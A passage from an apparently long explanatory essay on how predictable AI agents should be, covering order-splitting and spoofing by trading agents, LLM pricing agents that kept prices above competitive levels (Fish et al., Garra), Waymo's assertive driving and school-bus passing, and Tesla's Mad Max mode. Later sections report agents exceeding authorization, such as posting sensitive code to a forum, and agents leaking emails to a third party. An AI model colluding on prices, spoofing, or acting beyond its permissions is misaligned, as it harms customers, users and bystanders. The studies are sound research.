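| Four orders, with the plan hidden | 4,000 shares at £10.00 | £40,000 |
| Four orders, but others guess the plan after the first | 1,000 at £10.00, then 3,000 at £10.20 | £40,600 |

Splitting the order saves the fund £600 only if other traders can't detect the plan. They would soon notice an agent that bought exactly 1,000 shares every hour on the hour, so trading programs vary the size and timing of their orders. Many exchanges also accept iceberg orders, which display only part of their quantity.

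When the plan leaks, the £600 goes to the sellers, or to traders who buy the shares first and resell them to the fund. Those who sold to the hidden buyer at £10.00 would have liked to know that more orders were coming, but they received the price they asked for. Their strongest argument is that hidden demand takes longer to show up in prices, so some people sell just before the price rises. But if large funds couldn't hide their plans, the extra cost would fall on the people whose savings they invest.

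In the terms used for robot arms, the hidden orders are predictable but not legible. Anyone who knew that the fund wanted 4,000 shares would expect its agent to split the purchase into smaller orders. The fund needs to prevent others from inferring that goal from the first order.

#### Hiding an order and faking one

Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose the fund's agent, which wants to buy, posts an offer to sell 20,000 shares at £10.05. Other sellers expect the price to fall and cut their own offers to £9.90. The agent buys its 4,000 shares for £39,600 and cancels the fake offer. It has saved another £400, this time by giving the other sellers a false forecast. US law has explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010, and regulators also pursue it in share markets as manipulation.

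Anyone who accepts the visible part of an iceberg order gets a real trade, whereas a spoofer places an order hoping that nobody will accept it. Spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing the order, so frequent cancellations don't prove it. An honest market-maker also cancels orders whenever the market price moves.

That makes the ban difficult to apply to software that learns. If a developer rewards a trading agent only for profit, the agent could learn to post and cancel large orders without anyone having planned it. A court that examined the programmer's state of mind, as the Singapore Court of Appeal has done, would find no bad intention, and the majority in that court limited the approach to deterministic software. An exchange could instead require every order to stand for a minimum time. This would be easier to check, but market-makers would probably charge more to cover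 the risk of trading at an outdated price.

### When sellers can forecast each other

Sellers can also benefit from being predictable to each other, at their customers' expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could write notes to themselves for the next round, but they could communicate with each other only through their prices.

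The researchers told both agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. They tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One version added that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged some risky or aggressive pricing and reminded the agent that pricing below its competitor usually brings more sales.

The agents charged more than the competitive price with both versions. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone if they competed only once. Prices were substantially higher with the profitability version, and the firms' combined profit came close to what a monopolist owning both would earn.

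The study's demand formula shows why a firm might keep its price up. Each item costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.473, and the monopoly price is 1.925, or 31% higher. The profits below follow from this formula.

| Prices in one round | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.65 and B stays at 1.925 | 41.2 | 19.5 |

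Firm A gains about 7.4 in the round when it undercuts B. If B then drops to the competitive price, A can earn at most 22.3, about 11.5 less than it earned when both prices were high. One round of retaliation wipes out the gain, so A has good reason not to cut its price if it can predict the retaliation. Both firms benefit from B's predictability here, and their customers pay higher prices.

#### Did the agents fear a price war?

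Fish and colleagues searched about 88,000 sentences in the agents' notes and found 239 that mentioned a price war, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because these were so rare, they also tested whether such sentences affected prices. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted plans to undercut the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

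The agents responded to each other's prices, though less strongly than in the example above. With the profitability version, a cut of 0.275 by one firm (the size of A's cut in the table) would predict a cut of only about 0.03 by the other in the next round. This is an average over all price changes, so it may understate the response to a sudden large cut. Still, the small response suggests that an agent could have undercut its rival more often than it did, and that both caution and actual retaliation kept prices up.

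#### Newer models and possible remedies

The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a different kind of market, where firms decide how much of several products to supply, and found that AI agents divided the market among themselves.

The effect varies a good deal between models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-firm experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1.

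| Instructions | Runs above the competitive price | Runs above the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Don't undermine profitability | 76% | About 5% |
| Lower prices bring more sales | 29% | None |

With the second set of instructions, the average price was below the competitive price. Whether the market overcharged customers therefore depended largely on a few words in the instructions, and a shop owner could easily choose the wrong ones without meaning any harm.

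Garra then tested three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the profitability instructions. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with that extra seller. Damages would be harder to set in a real market, because a regulator has no demand formula to calculate the competitive price from.

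Real markets also have more sellers than these simulations, and their demand changes. Fish and colleagues cite a study that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This fits their concern, but such firms may have raised margins for other reasons, such as better forecasts of demand.

### Agents that bargain and run shops

An agent running a shop can usually contact its competitors by email or some other means, which the pricing experiments did not allow. It can ask a rival to keep prices up without having to infer anything from a hundred rounds of past prices. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 test by Andon Labs, on a benchmark in which AI models running simulated vending businesses had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

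Bargaining agents have a different secret to protect, which is the worst price their user would accept. Suppose the seller of a used camera would take as little as £200 and the buyer would pay up to £260. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. If the buyer's agent learns the seller's minimum, it can offer £201 and refuse to go higher, which leaves the seller with £1 of the £60 gain they could have shared.

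Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024), in *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, simulated more than 30 negotiations over a used camera, with AI agents as buyer and seller. In one common failure, the seller's agent accepted a price just below its limit. The researchers showed transcripts of this and five other failures to ten people, who imagined that the agent was selling for them. One called going below the limit "breaking the rules and unacceptable", while another was satisfied because negotiations are flexible. Two worried that buyers would find and exploit the agent's weaknesses if it disclosed that it was a bot, though most participants favoured disclosure.

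Participants also cared about their reputations as sellers. One said the last thing she wanted was for a bot to promise something she would have to back out of. Ten people at one American organisation can't represent sellers in general, but it makes sense for a seller to want both a secret limit and an agent that keeps its promises.

### Predictable conduct and disclosed intentions

An agent can be reliable about what it has agreed without revealing what it plans to do next.

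| Agent | What others should be able to predict | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| The pension fund's buyer | The orders it displays are real, and it pays for what it buys | How many more shares it wants |
| The camera seller | The camera matches its description, and an agreed price stands | The lowest acceptable price |
| A shop's pricing agent | Customers pay the price on display | Next week's price |

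A counterparty who can predict the conduct in the middle column can plan deliveries and payments. The information in the right-hand column would mostly help that counterparty get a better deal at the user's expense. A shop can also protect customers by keeping its next price private, because competitors who know the price can match it. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises companies not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, since regulators might treat publication as communication with competitors.

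Following terms and rules doesn't always make behavior predictable. B2C2's software followed the exchange's rules, and the result still astonished everyone, including Boonen. The exchange could have prevented this without making B2C2 reveal its fallback price, by rejecting any trade more than 10% above the recent market rate. The two traders would then have paid at most 13.6 bitcoin for their 309 ether. But some forced purchases would not have gone through, and Quoine would have waited longer for traders to repay their loans.

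Keeping an agent's plans private does less to prevent high prices, because competitors can learn how it responds to a price cut by watching it. The pricing agents in the experiments never disclosed their plans to each other. A regulator who wants to prevent high prices has to change what the agents gain from them, or see how the agents set prices. Giving a regulator confidential access to that information doesn't carry the same risk as publishing it, because competitors learn nothing. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department has warned companies that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

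An agent's description of its intentions is a poor substitute for a record of its behavior. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers if it helped set prices. It answered that it would not, and that such coordination was illegal and unethical in many places. Agents built on GPT-4 had already kept prices above the competitive level in the researchers' experiment.

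## Which expectations should count?

Two sellers who keep their prices high come to expect high prices from each other, but few people would say that either has a right to them, however accurate the expectation. Drivers' expectations are harder to dismiss, because people rely on them to avoid collisions. But drivers often expect others to break the rules, and a robotaxi company has to decide whether its cars should behave as expected.

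### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars used to be so polite that they always yielded when they tied with another car at a four-way stop, the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). During 2025 the company made its whole fleet more assertive, rather than offering passengers an optional aggressive mode. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company could not have expanded in San Francisco without the change.

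His colleague David Margines defended it on grounds of predictability. "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable," he told the San Francisco Chronicle, in remarks that SFist quoted. His reasoning was that assertive cars blend in and do what people expect of human drivers. This is plausible for a car that goes promptly when its turn comes, which is lawful as well as expected. Other examples from that year are harder to defend:

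- **Crossing a double line.** Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. Ludwick said that a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go around it, and that Waymos now do the same.
- **Rolling starts.** SFist describes Waymos starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road, which is common among human drivers but technically against the rules. One pedestrian told the Journal that a Waymo caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it.
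- **Rolling stops.** A San Francisco resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without stopping. This is second-hand, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.
- **The illegal U-turn in San Bruno.** Waymo would not discuss particular incidents, but told Bindley that it had not set out to make its cars bend rules.

The U-turn doesn't support Margines, since a driver who sees a no-U-turn sign expects other cars to obey it. The rolling stop is the best test of his argument because so many people do it. But rolling through a stop sign benefits people in cars, while many of the people the sign protects are on foot. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did. That is reassuring about injuries so far, but the figures combine miles from before and after the change.

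### Passing the school bus

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, so that children can cross the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes treated the car as holding up the bus and drove on to clear the way. The software thus responded to a wish wrongly attributed to the bus driver, while the bus displayed a clear instruction to wait.

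Waymo updated its cars by 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

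The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating one from 12 January, which it describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo stopped for a bus, and its software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

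In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query does not establish that the fix failed, and the January case had a separate cause, the assistant's wrong answer.

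Anyone watching the street that morning could have predicted that the next car might well pass the bus, though that gave nobody a reason to pass it. Comparing Waymo with human drivers is a sensible way to measure risk, but a child stepping off the bus needs every car to stop, including those whose drivers usually don't.

### When does a forecast create a claim?

Three philosophers help explain why some forecasts give people a claim on an agent, meaning a reason, owed to them, for the agent to act in a certain way.

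#### Lewis on conventions

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis studied situations where people want to coordinate and have more than one good way to do it. Driving on the right, the standard example, is a convention because almost everyone does it, expects others to do it, and wants the next person to do it too. If almost everyone drove on the left, they would want the next person to drive on the left instead. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on.

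Bystanders have a strong claim to have their expectations met when those expectations rest on a convention. Other drivers rely on the convention, and a car that departs from it endangers them for no good reason, since its own passenger also wants to coordinate. Taking turns at a four-way stop is similar. Each driver would like to go first, but they all prefer a settled order to a collision or a long wait.

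The rolling stop fails Lewis's test because people at the junction want different things.

| Person | If most cars roll, does this person want the next one to roll? |
|---|---|
| Passenger in the car | Yes, it saves a second or two |
| Driver behind | Usually, because a full stop means more braking |
| Driver on the cross street | Often not, because a clear stop shows whose turn it is |
| Pedestrian about to cross | No, whatever other cars do |

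Rolling through the junction could still be a convention among drivers who follow each other along a quiet road. But a convention among some of the people at a junction can't bind the rest, and the pedestrian doesn't benefit from this one.

#### Bicchieri on social norms

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to (a normative expectation). If people do something only because others do it, she calls it a descriptive norm.

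Rolling stops seem to meet the first condition in many places, but probably not the second. Cossette Drossler, who told the Journal that she rolls through stop signs when it is safe, doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely in a quiet neighbourhood with nobody around. That preference falls short of a belief that drivers ought to roll. She also doesn't entirely trust Waymos to judge the risk. On this account, the driver behind a robotaxi can predict that it will roll but has no standing to complain when it stops.

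Researchers could check this by surveying drivers about how many others roll and how many others would disapprove of a full stop. If most people in a town disapproved of a full stop, rolling would be a social norm there. That still wouldn't mean a robotaxi should roll, because Bicchieri's account explains why people follow norms, including harmful ones, but doesn't justify those norms.

Her experiments also give a reason to be careful about copying what people do. In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Erte Xiao had people divide money after learning what others had done or approved of. When the two conflicted, people mostly followed what others had done. Thousands of robotaxis rolling through stop signs might weaken the norm of stopping, even if everybody still approved of it.

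#### Scanlon on expectations one has created

One principle in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) applies to people who have intentionally or negligently led someone to expect them to act in a certain way. If they have good reason to believe that this person would lose significantly by relying on that expectation, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. They can do what the person expects, but a timely warning may be enough.

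He has a stricter principle for promises and similar assurances. If I knowingly assure you that I will do something, because you want to be sure of it, and we both understand this, then a warning is no longer enough, and I have to do it unless you release me or I have some special justification.

Suppose a robotaxi slows almost to a stop at a stop sign and a pedestrian steps out. Its slowing has led the pedestrian to expect it to wait, and they could be hurt if it doesn't. So the car has to wait, no matter how many local drivers would have rolled on. A car has no intentions of the kind Scanlon discusses, so the duty falls on the company, which knows how people interpret a slowing car.

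The company's public statements matter too. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully, so people who have read this have better grounds to expect a full stop from a Waymo than from the car in front of it. Waymo has not led the driver behind to expect a rolling stop. It may owe that driver gradual braking and working brake lights, but it does not owe them a rolling stop.

A planner that only minimises surprise uses none of this reasoning. If 70% of local drivers roll, a full stop has a surprisal of 1.7 bits and a roll has 0.5, so the planner rolls whether or not anybody is waiting to cross. A developer has to add the distinction between a forecast and a claim separately.

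### Hard cases

**Mistaken expectations.** A pedestrian who believes that robotaxis can stop instantly may step out ten metres in front of one that needs twenty to stop. If the company's advertising encouraged the belief, Scanlon's principle makes the company responsible for correcting it. If the belief came from a film, the car should still brake as hard as it can, because the need to protect the pedestrian doesn't depend on what they expected. Once a company such as Waymo learns that people often misread some movement of its cars, continuing to use that movement without any warning starts to look negligent.

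**Unjust expectations.** A cycling advocate told road.cc that robotaxi companies defend stopping in bike lanes as normal practice and what customers expect. Waymo disputes this account and says it puts the safety of other road users and its riders first. If customers do expect robotaxis to stop in bike lanes, their forecast would be accurate, and cyclists would probably share it. But the expectation doesn't entitle passengers to use the lane, because cyclists bear the risk and never agreed to it.

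Even an unjust expectation can affect how a car should act. If a driver behind a robotaxi wrongly assumes that it won't stop for a pedestrian, the robotaxi should still stop, because the pedestrian's claim takes priority, but it should brake early and gently if it can, so that the driver has time to react.

Bystanders' expectations can conflict. Drivers want traffic to flow, while a blind pedestrian may need to hear that a car has stopped before stepping into the road. An electric car creeping towards the line is quiet, and there is no clear moment when it is safe to cross. Suppose 300 cars use a junction each day and a full stop delays each by two seconds. The total delay is ten minutes, which could outweigh the minute or so that one blind pedestrian loses waiting for a car that never quite stops.

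Scanlon would reject that sum. He compares people's objections one at a time, so each driver can object only to losing two seconds, while the pedestrian can object to losing a minute or risking an injury. The pedestrian's objection is much stronger, which favors the full stop. But this method can't settle every conflict, because some full stops also endanger the driver behind, and then both people can object to a risk of injury.

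As a compromise, the car could roll only when it detects nobody nearby. This would remove much of the delay, but the blind pedestrian can't tell whether the car has detected them, so they would still have to wait for a full stop. It also depends on the sensors detecting anybody behind a parked van.

**Expectations the agent created.** Suppose Waymo's cars stop always giving way when they reach an intersection at the same time as another car. Drivers who learned to expect priority may then set off at the same moment as the Waymo. Waymo created that expectation by driving politely for years, even if it never meant to promise anything. It doesn't owe these drivers priority forever, because giving way was a favour that slowed its own passengers. But it owes them reasonable steps to prevent a collision, such as announcing the change and having its cars pull away gently at first.

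Sweden took such steps on a far larger scale when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967. The government ran a long publicity campaign, made the change on a fixed date and temporarily lowered speed limits. Software updates to self-driving cars usually come with much less warning. One such update introduced the school-bus fault, and a parent who had watched Waymos wait properly for buses in August had no sign in late September that the software had changed.

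A long record can even leave people worse informed than newcomers. Suppose a pedestrian has watched robotaxis stop fully 50 times, and after an update they roll half the time. A simple way to learn from experience, called the rule of succession, estimates the chance of a roll as

(rolls seen + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

After ten encounters with the new software, including five rolls, the pedestrian estimates 6 ÷ 62, or about 10%. A newcomer who has seen only those ten encounters estimates 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, which is correct. If the company had announced the update, the long-time resident could have discarded the old record and reached the same figure.

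### What experts would have the car do

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from academia and six from industry, what should guide a car in conflicts like these. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, such as legal compliance, fairness, trip efficiency and adapting to local norms.

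The experts also considered a dilemma in which a passenger is on the way to an important meeting and the car comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking. The opposite lane is empty for now, but no safe passing zone is in view. The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about the law, and treated efficiency, comfort and public acceptance as open to compromise. From this, Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car may sometimes depart from a rule when following it strictly would undermine important values and the car can justify the departure.

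The experts disagreed about local customs. One wanted cars to adapt to how people yield in each place, and another wanted them to uphold legal standards even where local habits are unsafe. Both can be right if the car follows customs that help people coordinate and ignores those that put somebody at risk. But the researchers found the experts partly through their own professional networks, and mostly heard about other road users' interests second-hand. Cyclists or blind pedestrians might have been less flexible about the law.

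It also helps to ask whom a rule protects. The double line mainly protects oncoming traffic and the people in the overtaking car. If the opposite lane is visibly clear for a long enough distance, crossing the line to pass a stopped truck endangers almost nobody, and waiting holds up everyone behind. A stop sign protects people who may be hard to detect, so a junction that looks empty is weaker evidence that rolling through is safe.

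Waymo's cars don't seem to apply this exception reliably. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van that had apparently parked in the lane. A double solid line kept the cars from passing. A driver who had read Ludwick's remarks a year earlier would have expected them to go around.

### Should the car act like a person or like a machine?

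Margines thinks robotaxis should drive the way human drivers do. The main advantage is that people already know how human drivers behave, so a tourist who has never seen a robotaxi can cope with one.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, also want automated vehicles to drive like people, but specifically like good drivers. They argue that the same code of conduct should apply to human drivers and automated vehicles, because this is fair and because drivers need to understand the cars around them without knowing or caring which are automated. Cars that communicated with each other could use more efficient manoeuvres, but Sartor and colleagues would give up some of that efficiency on roads shared with human drivers.

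One project translated part of the UK's Highway Code into logical rules that a vehicle's software can consult. The rules require drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign, so a car built to this design would stop fully, while a car that copied the average driver would roll through. The system has run only in a simple simulation so far, which shows that software can use the rules but doesn't show whether people find the car's behavior easy to predict.

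People who see a car drive like a human will assume that it also understands what a human would, but robotaxis fail in ways that people rarely do. For example, human drivers hardly ever mistake a school bus's extended stop arm for a signal to hurry past. Bystanders are less prepared for a mistake like this the more smoothly the car usually drives.

Alternatively, the car could be consistent and recognisably a machine. It might always stop fully, always wait the same time before moving and carry a light that shows when software is driving. Mercedes-Benz got permission in California and Nevada in 2023 to fit turquoise lights for this purpose. Bystanders who learned this pattern could apply it to thousands of cars, whereas knowing how one human driver behaves is little help in predicting the next.

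How well this works depends on how fast people learn. Most players of the online bridge game learned within 20 crossings that the self-driving car would yield, but they had a reason to experiment, and each crossing gave them immediate feedback. Consistency is also not enough if the pattern is strange. In early results that Dragan and Srinivasa mention, practice helped people much less with unnatural motion. Neither result shows how long children or older pedestrians would need to learn on a real street.

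Suppose it takes ten encounters to learn a robotaxi's habits. Someone in central San Francisco who meets five a day learns them in two days, while a visitor who meets two a day on a three-day trip leaves before learning them. Machine-like conduct is therefore hardest on visitors and on everyone in a city where the service has just opened. If each company chose its own pattern, residents would also have to learn several and tell the cars apart. Human-like conduct spares newcomers most of this learning, but it exposes them to any bad habits the cars copy. A visitor from a town where drivers stop fully may not expect a rolling stop.

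The best arrangement is probably a mixture of custom and formal rules. A robotaxi can follow human custom in signalling, taking turns and leaving gaps, where people mostly want to coordinate and a newcomer already knows what to do. When custom endangers the people a rule protects, the robotaxi can follow the rule every time. That would surprise some local drivers, but a newcomer who has learned the rules of the road would expect it.

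## Who should decide how far the user's wishes prevail?

In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver assistance system, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. According to the release notes, which Electrek quotes, Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another FSD profile. Tesla also reposted a social media message praising the way the mode weaves through traffic. The message included the line "If you are running late, this is the mode for you", according to *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025).

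The driver of a Tesla chooses its profile. People in the next lane have no say in that choice and can't even tell which profile the car is using.

In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid mentions reports that Mad Max mode may go as fast as 85 mph. Driving at 85 mph instead of 65 saves the driver about two minutes and ten seconds over ten miles of clear freeway. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs about 71% more road to stop once the brakes are on, and everyone nearby shares the added risk without saving any time.

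### What the regulator has done

NHTSA asked Tesla about the Mad Max profile that same month, after people reported online that cars using it could exceed speed limits. The agency also said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". It does not appear to have published any finding about the profile by late 2026.

NHTSA was already investigating other violations by cars using FSD. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, mostly about cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. The reports include 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due on 19 January. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) names red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railroad crossings as suspected problems, but not speeding or Mad Max.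 NHTSA was still giving Tesla more time two months after the deadline, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

This investigation mainly concerns behaviour that surprises the person supervising the car. NHTSA wants to know whether FSD makes some moves so suddenly that even an attentive driver has no time to stop them. A swerve may surprise the driver in the next lane without surprising a driver who picked Mad Max and expects it to swerve.

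### Leaving it to the user

People already decide how to drive. One driver stays in the slow lane at 60 mph, another overtakes whenever there is a gap, and others on the road put up with both as long as neither breaks the rules. The user also knows things that nobody else does, such as whether they are trying to catch the last train of the night. If an agent seemed to side with strangers, people would have good reason not to rely on it. Some might go back to driving themselves, as Millard-Ball foresaw, perhaps less carefully than a robotaxi would.

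However, consequences restrain people who drive themselves. They share the risk of a crash, see the other driver's reaction, and pay the fine. Someone who supervises a Tesla still pays the fine. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, describes a Tesla that Colorado police stopped for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver insisted that FSD had been driving, and the police replied that the driver was still legally responsible. A robotaxi passenger doesn't get the ticket, so if the right to choose comes from bearing the consequences, that passenger has a weaker claim to it than a Tesla driver.

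Tesla also decides much of what its menu of profiles appears to leave to the driver. It removed the setting that let drivers choose the car's maximum speed, which bothers Magid, who owns a Model 3. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, has refused to restore it and called user-set limits an anti-pattern, meaning a common design that does more harm than good. A driver who wants the car to change lanes often but never exceed the speed limit cannot choose that combination.

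Agents don't always follow their users' decisions, either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from documented cases in which an agent exceeded its authorization. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent read an online forum but not post there. During a test run, the agent posted sensitive code in a forum reply, then reported the correct fix.

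Across 6,864 runs with four AI models, agents did something unauthorised 19.2% of the time. The rate was 14.0% when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they did not. The agents chose whether to ask, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the tasks or the models. Still, a user who wants to stay in charge probably needs an agent that checks. But asking users what they want doesn't establish what the people on the forum, or in the next lane, should have to put up with.

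### What loyalty permits

The worry about trust has a counterpart in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. The person they act for is the principal, which in the case of an AI agent would usually be the user. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, examine four of the duties that US law imposes on a human agent:

- loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests first
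- disclosure of facts that matter to the principal
- care
- obedience to the principal's lawful instructions

These are fiduciary duties, the duties of someone whom another person trusts to use judgement on their behalf.

Loyalty mainly protects the principal from an agent who stands to gain from a different outcome. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with the seller. A robotaxi company would be doing something similar if it dropped passengers in the traffic lane so that its cars could reach the next fare sooner. When its cars wait for cyclists, the passenger loses a few seconds, but the company doesn't benefit from the delay.

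Loyalty also forbids an agent from working for someone on the other side of a deal without consent. An agent buying a used camera may keep its user's highest price secret and need not raise its offer out of sympathy for the seller, but it may not lie about whether the user can pay. Riedl and Desai write that the principal's authority "never supersedes the law," and Cheong and colleagues explain that human agents remain personally liable to outsiders for their own negligence and fraud, even when they follow instructions.

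Fiduciary law lets a loyal agent compete with outsiders and disappoint them, but not defraud or carelessly injure them. It gives less guidance on whether an agent may startle someone to save its principal 20 seconds.

Lange holds that the developer, not the software, owes the user fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. He treats these duties as weighty but not absolute, and he takes no stand on how they bear on conflicts between users and society. Candour could answer much of the worry about trust. If a robotaxi company tells people before they book that its cars stop only at the kerb, a passenger who dislikes this can take another taxi, and nobody pays for loyalty that the company secretly withholds. Lange's argument applies to assistants that people come to rely on over weeks or months, so it may not cover a ten-minute ride, but the company could still easily disclose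 its policy.

An agent can also be too accommodating to outsiders. Cheong and colleagues describe an incident in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent. The researchers call this third-party capture. An agent therefore has to consider bystanders' interests without taking their orders. A robotaxi should brake for a cyclist, but it shouldn't change its destination because the cyclist tells it to.

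Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, want developers to add loyalty to the values they train into AI agents. They use agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They don't propose applying it directly to software, because penalties that discipline a person have no effect on a program. Agency law only partly supports the user's side of the argument, because it also protects the third parties an agent deals with.

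### Letting developers set defaults and limits

The developer has records of thousands of trips, while a passenger knows about only one. If drivers keep braking hard behind its cars outside a particular station, the developer can find this out and move the stopping place. Because the developer's setting governs the whole fleet, people on the street also have a better chance of learning what to expect. The developer also chooses the planner's weights for courtesy and surprise, whether or not it thinks of this as a moral decision.

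Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the rules the company wants its Claude models to follow, gives them three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the models, and the people who use them. Its standards of professional conduct include "Not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf". It asks Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also asks for "a very strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways". This default comes close to making predictability an alignment target, but its main purpose is to keep Claude from acting on strange moral conclusions, not to help bystanders plan.

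OpenAI (2025) relies more on who gave an instruction. Under the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a model should obey users and developers except when an instruction falls into "specific categories that require refusal or safe completion". The document mentions "controlling side effects" as a way to reduce the impact of the model's errors. In an article on its approach, OpenAI says the model should fill gaps in instructions while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said one of its aims was to prevent "serious harm to our users or others".

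| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties | Don't harm or deceive them for a principal | Prevent serious harm to them |
| Side effects | Take special care before destructive actions | Control them, especially when filling in gaps |
| Conventional behaviour | A strong default | Follow the chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source |

Suppose a user asks an agent to reserve tables at five restaurants for Saturday night, so that the party can choose at the last minute. Four of the restaurants will hold a table that goes unused. The harm to each is real but minor, and the request doesn't resemble those that models usually refuse. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are less clear about minor harms like these than about grave ones. OpenAI's rules seem to favour making the bookings, perhaps with a mention of the side effects. Anthropic's rules give the model more reason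 to object, since each booking gives a restaurant a false idea of who is coming, but much depends on what Claude counts as deception.

These rules are for general-purpose models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Neither document is a driving policy, though a robotaxi company could publish a similar document about how its cars should behave around other people on the road.

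The main objection to leaving the decision to developers is that users pay them and bystanders don't. According to Magid, FSD costs $8,000 to buy or $99 a month. Competition can make developers favor users even more, because a company whose cars hold back may lose customers to one whose cars push ahead, while bystanders can't switch to a more careful developer. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reports on tests of FSD around Brussels by a Belgian road-safety group. In September 2026 the group found that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where it was tested and tried to pass cyclists where this was prohibited.

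### A floor set by law

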